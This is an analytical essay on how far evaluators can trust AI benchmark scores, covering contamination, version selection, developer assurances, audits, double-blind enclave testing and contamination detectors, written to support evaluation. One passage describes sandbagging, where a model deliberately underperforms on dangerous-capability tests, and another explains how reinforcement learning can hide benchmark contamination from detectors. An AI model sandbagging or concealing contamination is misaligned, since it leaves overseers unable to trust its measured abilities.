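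Chatbot Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard is a separate benchmark, so a gain on one needn't carry over to the other. They also said the simulation doesn't describe their site. Any developer could test several versions, they argued, and if the versions really differ, choosing the one people like best gives users a better model and leaves its rating accurate. Votes cast after a model's release also reduce the effect of early luck. The argument holds for real differences, but not for the part of a difference that comes from chance, as it did with the two identical copies. It also fails if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. In April 2025, an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

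Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model on a fixed set of 300 questions and reports only the best score. If each version can be expected to solve half the questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Through luck alone, the best of ten independent scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, or 4.4 points. With 100 questions, the figure is 7.7 points. Both figures should be lower in practice, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same questions. Reporting only the best score can change the order of models with similar scores, but it will rarely take a weak model to the top.

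### Ranges for q and for inflation

These findings let us replace a guess with a range based partly on measurements. For old public tests, the studies directly measured differences of up to 8 or 13 points in arithmetic, and usually 10 to 20 points in the AIME comparison. The leading models in the arithmetic study showed almost no difference. Everything else in the following table, including every value of q, is my judgement.

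For each kind of test, the evaluator needs the probability q that the score was inflated at all and the probability that it was inflated by at least 10 points. The second matters because a model that can solve less than half of the chemistry problems needs roughly that much help to reach 60%. The last column shows how a high score would change her 5% prior. It assumes that a capable model gets a high score half the time, and that an incapable model's probability of getting one is 1% from luck plus the probability of inflation by 10 points or more.

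| Kind of test | q (any inflation) | Usual inflation, if there is any | Probability of 10 points or more | Capable, after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old public test | 60–95% | 1–10 points | 15–40% | 6–14% |
| Private test whose questions the developer has | 15–50% | 1–10 points | 5–15% | 14–30% |
| Private test the developer has never seen | 5–20% | 0–5 points | 0.5–3% | 40–64% |

I set q high for old public tests mostly because researchers easily found signs that models from several companies had memorized them. I put the probability of a large inflation much lower because the score drops varied so much between developers. Researchers may be more likely to study a test they already suspect, which would make inflation look more common than it is. On the other hand, a new set that copies the style of an old one can't reveal training aimed at that style, so some of the measured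 drops are too small.

The second row is the least certain. No direct measurement supports its q, because every comparison of old and new questions above used public tests. A developer that holds private questions can do most of what it could do with public ones. I still give this row a lower q because the developer would have to decide to do so or be careless with its files, whereas public questions can get into the training data without anyone intending it.

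For a test that the developer has never seen, the main remaining risks are selection among versions, answers the model could have learned elsewhere, and questions that leaked when someone ran an earlier model on them. The calculation for ten versions suggests that selection usually adds less than 5 points. The probability of a serious leak depends on who has handled the questions, and an evaluator who knows who they are should use that information instead of the range in the table.

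The earlier tables in the chemistry example kept b, the probability that a compromised test gives a high score, at 0.8. The evaluator can therefore get q from the new ranges by dividing the probability of large inflation by 0.8. This makes q about 19–50% for an old public test, 6–19% for a private test whose questions the developer has, and 0.6–4% for one it has never seen. Her original choice of 20% is slightly above the range for her case, but it is still defensible if she thinks companies with weak models are more likely to take advantage of their access.

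## How much should a developer's assurance count?

Suppose the chemistry company responds to the evaluator's doubts by promising that it did not train the model on the benchmark's problems. An honest company would probably say this, but a dishonest or careless one might say it too. The promise is useful to her only if it is more likely to come from a company whose score is clean. We will call this ratio the strength of an assurance:

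strength = probability of the assurance if the score is clean / probability of the assurance if the score is compromised

Suppose 90% of companies with clean scores would make the promise, and so would 60% of companies with compromised scores. The strength of the promise is then 90/60, or 1.5. The evaluator had set q at 20%, so her odds of a compromise were 1 to 4. Dividing them by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, which lowers q to 14%. A high score now raises the probability that the model is capable from 5% to 19%. Without the promise, it would raise it to 15%.

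She gets the same answer if she hears the promise after seeing the score, as long as the company's willingness to make it depends only on whether the score is compromised. The score raises her probability of a compromise from 20% to 85%, and the promise then lowers it to 79%. Her probability that the model is capable is again 19%.

She would need an assurance with a strength of about 5 to bring q down to 5%, and about 25 to bring it down to 1%. A strength of 25 is a lot to ask, because it requires that no more than 4% of companies with compromised scores offer such an assurance, even if every company with a clean score does.

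### What a promise can and can't do

A promise can deter a company from misusing the problems only if the company makes it beforehand and would lose something by breaking it. Suppose that of every 100 companies like this one, 10 would knowingly train on the problems and another 10 would end up with compromised scores for other reasons. If a contract signed in advance stops five of the companies that would have cheated, q falls from 20% to 15% before anyone says what happened.

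Once a model has been trained, a developer can only report what it did, and the person speaking may sincerely deny training on a test without knowing that it was in the data. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, writes that even developers with policies against training on test data have difficulty keeping it out of their enormous training sets. This is plausible, although MLCommons has a benchmark with private questions to promote.

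A promise also has to cover the way the score was compromised. Critics of the FrontierMath promise pointed out that promising not to train on the problems doesn't rule out other ways of compromising the score.

We can put numbers on these weaknesses. Of 100 companies with compromised scores, suppose that 50 knowingly trained on the problems, 20 trained on them without noticing, and 30 raised their scores in some other way. Suppose also that 90% of the companies that believe they did not train on the problems will say so, and that 30% of those that know they did will lie. Then 15 liars, 18 companies that failed to notice and 27 that used another route all make the promise. That is 60 in total, as we assumed above. The following table shows what happens if we remove these problems one at a time:

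| What the evaluator can rely on | Companies with compromised scores that still promise | Strength | q | Capable, after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 60 of 100 | 1.5 | 14% | 19% |
| The company never lies | 45 of 100 | 2 | 11% | 22% |
| It never lies and would have noticed | 27 of 100 | 3.3 | 7% | 30% |
| It never lies, would have noticed, and its promise covers every route | 0 of 100 | no limit | 0% | 72% |

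People who argue about an assurance usually argue about whether the company is honest. With these numbers, complete trust in its honesty raises the evaluator's estimate by only three points. She would gain more by asking how the company checked and what exactly it is promising. (The table is a little harsh on narrow promises, because choosing among versions usually inflates a score less than training on the answers does.)

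Besiroglu revealed the verbal agreement between Epoch and OpenAI without saying when they had made it. If they made it before OpenAI received the problems, it may have had some deterrent effect. But few outsiders could have known about it, so OpenAI would have risked little public embarrassment by breaking it.

The agreement was also weak evidence of what happened. Besiroglu worked for Epoch, so he could vouch for what OpenAI had agreed to but not for what it had done. McAleese worked at OpenAI, and inventing his claim about when it froze the training data would have been risky, because any colleague who knew the real dates could contradict him. He also ruled out more routes than the agreement did. A strength of about 2 seems reasonable for his statement, while the verbal agreement alone probably deserves less than 1.5.

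### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey. Suppose an expert knows a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A listener wants to guess it as closely as possible, but the expert wants the guess to be 10 too high. If the listener believed every report, the expert would add 10 to the number. The listener would expect this and subtract 10, so the expert would want to add more, and soon the listener couldn't rely on precise reports at all.

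The expert can still credibly say whether the number is above or below 30, but nothing more precise. The listener then guesses 65 or 15, the middle of each range. An expert whose number is exactly 30 would like a guess of 40, which is equally far from both. Experts with higher numbers prefer 65 and those with lower numbers prefer 15, so none gains by giving the wrong report. If the expert wanted the guess to be 25 or more too high, even this report would not be credible, and the listener would learn nothing.

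A company that wants everyone to trust its score, whether or not they should, has an even greater conflict of interest with its readers. If nothing discouraged lying, it would make the same promise in either case, and the promise would have a strength of exactly 1. Any additional strength has to come from whatever discourages lying. Employees may talk, customers may sue, and most people dislike telling a direct lie. An evaluator can therefore judge a promise by asking who would find out if it were false, and what would happen to the company then.

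### When silence is bad news

Sometimes a seller can stay silent but can't lie, because anyone can check its evidence. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed in 1981 that buyers should then be very suspicious of a seller that stays silent.

For example, suppose five companies each have a trustworthy audit of their own benchmark score. The audits found inflation of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. If all five stay silent, readers will assume each score is inflated by the average, 10 points. The companies with 0 and 5 points can look better by publishing their audits. The average among the rest is then 15, so the company with 10 points publishes too. That raises the average to 17.5, so the company with 15 points also publishes. Only the company with 20 points has nothing to gain by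 publishing, and readers can work out its result from its silence.

This reasoning holds only if readers know that the evidence exists and the company is free to publish it without much difficulty. Suppose five more companies have the same range of results, but each has signed a confidentiality clause that forbids publication, and readers can't tell which companies have signed. The free companies with 0, 5 and 10 points will still publish, but the one with 15 will not, because the average among the silent companies is only about 12. A company's silence is then only slightly worse news than having no information about it.

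Epoch was in this position when it launched FrontierMath without naming its sponsor. Its contract forbade disclosure, so its silence did not suggest that it knew of anything wrong with a score. OpenAI had less of an excuse, because it could have waived the confidentiality clause. But companies often keep commercial arrangements secret for ordinary reasons, so OpenAI's silence about the funding was only weak evidence about how it had used the problems. Until December 2024, most readers had no reason to think there was anything to disclose, so they could not have concluded anything from the silence.

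A missing assurance should worry an evaluator more if similar companies routinely give one, even if the assurance would only be a promise. In the chemistry example, 10% of companies with clean scores and 40% of those with compromised scores would not make the promise, so silence has a strength of one quarter and raises q from 20% to 50%. If only 30% of companies with clean scores and 20% of those with compromised scores would make the promise, the promise would still have a strength of 1.5, but silence would raise q only to 22%.

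### Ranking the forms of assurance

We can rank assurances by what would have to go wrong for the score to be compromised anyway. The strengths in this table are rough judgements for the chemistry example, not measurements:

| Assurance | How the score could still be compromised | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing has to go wrong, since the company has claimed nothing | 0.25–1 |
| Spoken promise | The company lies, doesn't know, or used a route it didn't mention | 1–1.5 |
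| Detailed public statement | A named person lies in public or is mistaken | 1.2–2 |
| Enforceable contract, signed beforehand | The company expects not to be caught, or breaks the contract by accident | 1.5–2.5 |
| Published decontamination check | The search misses paraphrases or leaves out some of the data | 1.5–2.5 |
| Outside audit of training data | The company hides data from the auditor, or the auditor overlooks it | 2–3 |
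| Withheld answers | The company works out the answers from the questions or finds them elsewhere | 3–8 |
| Technical barrier around questions and answers | The barrier fails, the questions leak some other way, or the company picks its best version | 6–40 |

Even a perfect audit of the training data could not have a strength above 3.3 here, because 30 of the 100 compromised scores had nothing to do with training. Only withheld answers and technical barriers can reach the strength of 5 needed to lower q to 5%. A determined company may get around these measures, but it can't do so by accidentally mishandling its own files, because it never had the material.

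The evaluator also can't multiply the strengths of assurances that would be wrong for the same reason. If a company trained on the problems without noticing, its spoken promise, public statement and signed contract will all be wrong. Two promises of strength 1.5 from the same uninformed company may together be hardly stronger than one promise. A promise and an outside audit are better, because the auditor might find what the company missed.

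An audit's value depends on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits, leads the project.

At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing a model, mostly through the developer's interface. They take what the developer tells them largely at face value and can't detect deliberate concealment. For a doubtful benchmark score, this adds little to a public statement, though the auditors can run their own private tests. AAL-2 takes months. Auditors see samples of the training data and repeat some of the developer's evaluations, so they can catch selective reporting of good results. But they assume the samples are representative, and they could still miss a hidden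 training run.

AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors see all the training data and can examine any part of the company over several years. Someone other than the company has to pay them. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Such a party would need AAL-4, which adds unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware itself, so that auditors can detect deliberate deception.

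In January 2026 only AAL-1 was ready for use. The group expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year and was uncertain about the higher levels. It loosely estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Few companies will pay that much to defend one benchmark score, but an audit they need for other reasons could also cover their scores.

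### What sponsored drug trials can tell us

A company that paid for a benchmark may say that its money had no influence on the result. Nobody has measured how often this is true of AI benchmarks, but medical researchers have compared thousands of drug trials with different sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review of this work published by Cochrane, concluded that trials sponsored by the manufacturer lead to more favourable results and conclusions than other trials.

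*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) reports figures from a review of 75 studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

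Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most of these checks, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Sismondo, a philosopher, argues that companies get favourable results mainly by controlling the research. They can compare their drug with a weak alternative, choose a dose or patient group that favours it, and leave disappointing trials unpublished. Likewise, an evaluator may find nothing wrong with a benchmark's questions or grading even though the company chose which model version to test and which result to announce.

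Companies may sponsor trials of drugs that are more likely to work, so Sismondo goes too far in thinking that only bias can explain the figures. But this would not explain why Lundh and colleagues also found that written conclusions agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies. That finding comes from only six papers, but it is a good reason to read the scores in a company's report as well as its summary.

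The value of q implied by the ratio of 1.27 depends heavily on how often clean tests give favourable results. The evaluator thought a clean chemistry test would give a high score only about 3.5% of the time. If sponsorship multiplied that by 1.27, q would be about 1%. If half of all clean tests gave a favourable result, as in the example of 100 trials, the same ratio would imply a q of about 45%, still assuming that compromised tests are favourable 80% of the time.

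Benchmarks also differ from drug trials in that a model can memorise the answers. But a drug company can design a new trial around each product, while a benchmark's problems are usually the same for every model. The trial evidence is also old, since Lundh and colleagues searched for studies only up to 2015. The comparison supports treating a sponsor's control as a risk even when everything looks well run, but the evaluator can't use it to estimate how large that risk is.

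### When the developer wants a low score

A company may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, because a high score could delay a release or bring new restrictions. Low scores on these tests therefore need as much scrutiny as high scores on other tests.

To get a low score, though, the company could test a weaker version of the model, give it too little time or too few tools, or leave on safeguards that make it refuse to answer. A model may also deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. A promise that the model never saw the questions would not rule out any of these.

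Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability. On a fair test, 10% of models with the ability and 98% of those without it would get a low score, so a low score would reduce her estimate to 4%. But if there is a 20% chance that the test understates the model's ability, in which case a model with the dangerous ability would score low 90% of the time, a low score reduces her estimate only to 10%. She then has to decide whether a 10% risk is acceptable.

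She needs assurance that the testers tried hard enough with the right model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a company could use one version of a model for an outside evaluation and sell another. They suggest giving every version an identification number, which need not reveal how the model works. They also recommend letting evaluators use a version without safeguards, to find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed. In AVERI's scheme, auditors at AAL-2 can remove a model's safeguards and look for signs of sandbagging, and they compare the audited model with the deployed one.

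A high score is easier to believe when the company had a reason to avoid it. But some companies may welcome a frightening score as proof of how powerful their model is, so the evaluator has to consider what each company wanted.

### Testing a model without showing the questions

An outside evaluator who tests a model through the developer's interface, as ARC Prize does with its Semi-Private set, has to trust the developer not to keep her questions. She could avoid this by running the model on her own computers, but developers rarely give anyone a copy of a valuable model.

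In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners reported a way around this. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), outsiders tested a Google model without seeing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and without showing Google their questions. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software that coordinated the tests.

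Both tests were about harmful content, so Google had the usual reason to want a good result. A developer that had seen the prompts could train its model to refuse those particular requests. The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark, which no model had ever processed.

The pilot described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the full set of hashes with a secret key stored inside it, so the enclave can prove what software it is running. Each side can compare these hashes with the ones it expects before it sends anything.

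The weights and the prompts then travel to the enclave through separate encrypted connections. No code runs until both sides approve it. The evaluator receives the results, and the enclave shuts down. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. In the AVERI test, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses.

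The approval step is difficult because each side may have secrets in its code. Google doesn't want to reveal exactly how its model runs, but a hidden piece of code could copy the prompts and send them out. To solve this, each side can hide parts of its code as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. Everyone can inspect these functions, and none of them can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can approve code she can't fully read.

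The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Trask and colleagues say that rewriting Gemini's software to use only public functions would have been too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it against the list, a limitation it knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that its code matched the published source, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running.

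An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against them. Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, wrote code that nobody else could inspect and took part in the verification. Isaac and colleagues' claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore stronger than the technical report supports. More accurately, Google would have had to subvert its own system to see them. That is still a much better assurance than a promise to delete the prompts, because it leaves far less room for accidents.

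The score could still be compromised if the people who wrote the prompts leaked them or if the developer trained on similar ones. Trask and colleagues don't describe any check that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use. Google's staff and OpenMined, which wants others to adopt its software, wrote much of the report. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a newsletter, AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report instead of publishing a score. The public can therefore assess how the test was run but can't see the result.

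The pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used five rows of public data and GPT-2, an old public model. Encryption adds less than 5% computing overhead. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. The pilot also used a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many working together.

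An enclave can't make an old score more trustworthy. The chemistry company already has the benchmark's problems, so an evaluator who wanted this kind of protection would need new problems that the company has never seen.

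## What can held-out questions and contamination tests settle?

Promises and audits are indirect evidence about whether a score is inflated. If a developer has the answers to only some of a benchmark's questions, an evaluator can test for inflation directly by comparing the model's score on those questions (the exposed set) with its score on the rest (the held-out set). Epoch AI has done this with several of OpenAI's models on FrontierMath.

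Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see. Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, had 290 private problems at the time. OpenAI had the wording of all 290 and the solutions to 237, which left 53 problems with held-out solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI had the wording and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch held out both for the other 20.

| Model | Part of the benchmark | Exposed set | Held-out set | Gap |
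|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points |

The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count every problem the model solved in at least one of two runs. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model did better on the problems OpenAI had. Epoch said neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was statistically significant.

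Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI's funding gives Epoch a conflict of interest here. Readers also can't check the comparisons, because both sets are private. But Epoch published the 52% and 42% figures, which aren't favorable to OpenAI.

### The ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3

GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better on the problems whose answers OpenAI had, as we would expect if access had inflated the score. Luck could also produce a gap. Suppose the two sets are equally hard and the model can solve about half of such problems. The standard error of the gap is then

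√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 points, mostly because the held-out set is small. Luck alone would produce a gap of ten points or more, in one direction or the other, about 19% of the time. Researchers usually call a gap significant only if luck would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which here would take about 15 points.

"Not significant" means that luck could explain the gap, not that there was no inflation. The true gap would have to be about 21 points for Epoch to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If access had added ten points, the result would still be "not significant" about 74% of the time, compared with 95% if access had added nothing. A finding of "not significant" alone therefore has a strength of 0.95/0.74, or about 1.3, less than the 1.5 of the chemistry company's spoken promise.

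The size of the gap is more informative, and it supports the opposite conclusion. If chance variation follows a normal distribution, a ten-point gap is about 2.4 times as likely with ten points of inflation as with none, and about three times as likely with no inflation as with 25 points. The data are therefore mild evidence for moderate inflation and against very large inflation.

Ten points of inflation fits the gap best, so the likelihood ratio for any particular amount of inflation over none is at most 2.4. An evaluator who considers every amount from 0 to 25 points equally likely would get a ratio of only about 1.6 in favour of some inflation, which would raise a q of 30% to 41%.

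More held-out problems would help, but Epoch would need about 1,130 of them to compare with the 237 exposed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point inflation. An evaluator who only wants to know how good the model is can ignore the gap and use the held-out score, which is 42% with a margin of error of about 13 points.

All of this assumes that the sets are equally hard. Even if Epoch chose the held-out problems at random from a new batch, as it had planned, the older problems could be easier or harder than the new ones.

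Errors in the benchmark could also produce a gap between the exposed and held-out scores. In May 2026, after all these comparisons, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure for problems with errors was 42%. Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro could solve 87% of the sound problems and got no credit for the faulty ones. If 40% of the exposed problems and 52% of the held-out ones were faulty, it would score 52% on the exposed set and 42% on the held-out set without any inflation. The held-out set would need only five or six more faulty problems than its proportional share. Epoch could check this by comparing the two sets again on the corrected version.

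Even if the exposed and held-out scores on Tiers 1–3 were equal, OpenAI's access could still have made a difference, because OpenAI had the wording of every problem. It could have written practice problems on the same topics, or picked a version of the model that seemed to handle all 290 well. Either would raise both scores, so comparing them can only detect an advantage that depends on having Epoch's solutions.

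### Why did OpenAI's models do better on held-out problems in Tier 4?

The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are a better test in this respect because OpenAI had neither their wording nor their solutions. But all three models did better on them than on the exposed problems. Seeing a problem's answer should not make a model worse at solving it, so something else must explain the gap.

Luck could explain the gaps. An exact calculation shows that luck would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's about 3% of the time, and one as large as GPT-5.4 Pro's about 7% of the time. We can't multiply these probabilities, because the models are related and were tested on the same 48 problems. If the held-out set happened to have more of the easy problems, every model would benefit. The agreement between the three models therefore suggests that the held-out problems are easier, at least for AI.

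If so, we can learn very little about inflation from the comparison. Suppose the held-out set is easier, and an uncontaminated model would score 45 points higher on it. A model whose score on the exposed questions was inflated by 15 points would then score 30 points higher on the held-out set, as GPT-5.4 Pro did. Epoch was right that it had found no evidence of over-fitting, but it had also found little evidence against it.

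Scores from other developers' models could show whether one set is harder than the other. OpenAI's access is exclusive, so Google and Anthropic had the answers to neither set. Epoch could calculate the gap between the sets for their models and subtract it from the gap for OpenAI's. If the rivals' models also score 30 points higher on the held-out problems in Tier 4, the sets differ in difficulty and there is no sign of inflation. If they also score ten points lower on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a difference in difficulty explains that gap too. Using several rivals' models would be best, since one model may just be good at the kind of mathematics that one set contains more of. Epoch's posts about these records give separate scores for the two sets only for OpenAI's models.

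Overall scores provide a cruder comparison. When Epoch ran the models by hand in late 2025, GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on Tier 4 by one problem. Digital Applied (2026), a blog, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at roughly 88% on the corrected Tier 4. This shows that a model can get a very high score without OpenAI's access, though it doesn't show how OpenAI got its scores.

GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score is so high that we hardly need separate figures for the held-out problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%, and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) gives the figure as 97.6%, which matches solving 40 of the 41 problems that are still private. Epoch removed seven problems from Tier 4 in June 2026. Even if all seven came from the held-out set, Astra would have solved at least 12 of the 13 that remained, or 92%. As long as Epoch has kept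 the held-out problems from OpenAI, leaked answers can't account for much of the score.

Holding questions out also doesn't prevent a model from finding a legitimate but unexpected shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch allows models to look up papers, but the model may have shown less mathematical ability than the author meant to test.

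### How the main contamination tests work

Most benchmarks have no held-out set, so researchers have to look for traces of the questions in the model's behavior. They can do this in several ways.

One kind of test uses the order of the questions. A benchmark's makers usually publish the questions in some arbitrary order, and a model that has trained on the file may find that order more familiar than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

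1. Join the questions in their published order and calculate how probable the model finds the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions many times and do the same for each shuffled version.
3. Count how many of the shuffled versions the model finds at least as probable as the original.

If the model has never seen the file, the published order is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. With 999 shuffles, it has a 1% chance of being among the top ten. A tester who reports contamination only in that case therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1%, a figure that is rarely known so exactly.

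*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of language models in many languages, applied this test to small open models with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. Every model except the basic version of Google's Gemma showed contamination. The result doesn't measure how many points the models gained. It also depends on the published order of the questions being arbitrary. If neighbouring questions are about the same passage, even a model that has never seen them may assign that order a higher probability. The test also misses a model that trained on the questions in a different order or one at a time.

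Membership inference tests whether an individual question was in a model's training data. The tester measures how confidently the model predicts the words of the question or its answer, and treats unusual confidence as a sign that it was trained on the question. A simple question may also be easy to predict, so some methods compare the model's confidence with that of a similar model that was not trained on the question, or with its own confidence on slightly altered versions. Others look only at the least predictable words, because a model is unlikely to get those right without having been trained on them.

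Testers can also rewrite a question so that its answer changes. A model that has memorised the old answer may repeat it, while one that can solve the problem should get the new answer. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, which the model also solved. This is good evidence that the model had not just recalled an answer, though only for one problem.

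FrontierMath provided a similar test by accident. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected the wording of one of its public example problems and noticed that several models had been correctly answering the misworded version. A model reciting the published answer would presumably have given the answer to the intended problem. But failing a rewritten question doesn't prove contamination, since the new version may be harder, and a contaminated model can still pass. The small model that Chai and colleagues trained on leaked questions got 97% on paraphrases of them.

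A related test for multiple-choice benchmarks hides one wrong option and asks the model to fill it in. According to Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Deng and colleagues found that some commercial models could do this, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions.

Finally, a benchmark's makers can prepare for a leak by putting a marker, such as a long random string, in every copy of the files and later checking whether a model can complete it. Nobody could guess such a string, so there are practically no false alarms. But a model trained on the questions will still pass if its developer copied them without the string or deleted it. A marker that is part of the questions is harder to remove. For example, the makers can write two equally good versions of each of 100 questions and toss a coin each time to decide which to publish.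 A model that hasn't seen the questions should assign the published version a higher probability about half the time, and has only about a 0.2% chance of doing so for 65 or more of the 100.

Wrong answers in a private answer key can also help show whether a model was trained on it. If OpenAI had trained a model on the FrontierMath answer key before Epoch corrected it, the model should tend to repeat its mistakes. Epoch could count how often OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers and compare this with other companies' models. Digital Applied infers from the change in scores after the correction that the errors had mostly caused models' correct answers to be marked wrong, which would mean those models were not repeating the key's mistakes.

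### What a negative test is worth

To use a test result, the evaluator needs to know the test's false-alarm rate and its hit rate, which is the share of compromised scores it detects. Suppose someone runs a question-order test with a 1% false-alarm rate on the chemistry company's model. We assumed earlier that of 100 companies with compromised scores, 70 had trained on the problems, knowingly or not, and 30 had raised their scores in some other way. If the test detects half of the 70 and none of the 30, its hit rate is 35%.

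A positive result is then 35 times as likely if the score is compromised as if it is clean, and would raise her q from 20% to 90%. A negative result comes from 99% of clean scores and 65% of compromised ones, so it is only about 1.5 times as likely (99/65) if the score is clean. It would lower q to 14%, as the company's spoken promise did.

If a contamination test has few false alarms but misses many cases, a positive result is strong evidence that the model saw the questions, but a negative result is only weak evidence that it didn't. Even with a positive result, the evaluator can't tell how much the exposure raised the company's score, since the model may have seen the questions once and learned little from them.

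The hit rate of 50% was a guess, and for recent models it may be much too high. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models to test how well ten methods could detect the contamination. They trained a model on ordinary data and a random half of the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. It scored 47.2% on average, while a copy trained only on the ordinary data scored 38.4%, so the contamination added 8.8 points.

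Each method had to distinguish the half of the questions that were in the training data from the half that were not. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen seen question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing would score 50%. The best method, which compares the model with a reference model, scored 89%.

The detectors became less accurate when they trained the contaminated model further with reinforcement learning, a standard step in making reasoning models. The model wrote several solutions to each problem and learned to favour those that did better than the others. The best detector's AUROC fell to 80% when this training used only ordinary problems, and to 75% when it also included the leaked questions. Several simpler detectors fell from about 75% to about 60%, and one ended up no better than guessing.

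The model had not forgotten what it learned from the leak. Wang and colleagues report that it still scored about 7 points higher than the clean model. That gap slightly overstates the leak's effect, because the clean model had not had any reinforcement learning. The gap was about 5 points when the clean model had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

The detectors depend on the model being more confident about questions it has seen. Reinforcement learning made the model more confident about all the questions, and the gap in confidence between seen and unseen ones shrank. Wang and colleagues traced this largely to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much a single training step can change the model. Without clipping, reinforcement learning hardly lowered a simple detector's AUROC. Because clipping is common, a developer could hide contamination without meaning to.

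They also contaminated three finished reasoning models as the last step of training. Their average scores rose by 11.8, 4.8 and 2.7 points, and the best earlier detection method had an average AUROC of only 59%. The models also became more confident about unseen questions, which suggests they learned something about how to solve such problems. If so, part of the gain may not be inflation.

We can convert the AUROC figures into hit rates by assuming that the suspicion scores of seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of the same width. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best detector would do as follows on a single question:

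| When the contamination happened | AUROC | Hit rate | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | Strength of a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reinforcement learning | 89% | 54% | 11 | 2.1 |
| Before reinforcement learning that included the leaked questions | 75% | 24% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| As the last step of training | 59% | 9% | 1.8 | 1.0 |

A tester can detect contamination more reliably by combining results from many questions, since even a weak sign can become clear over a few hundred. But she then needs a set of similar questions that the model has certainly not seen, and with that set, she can also directly compare the model's scores on the two sets.

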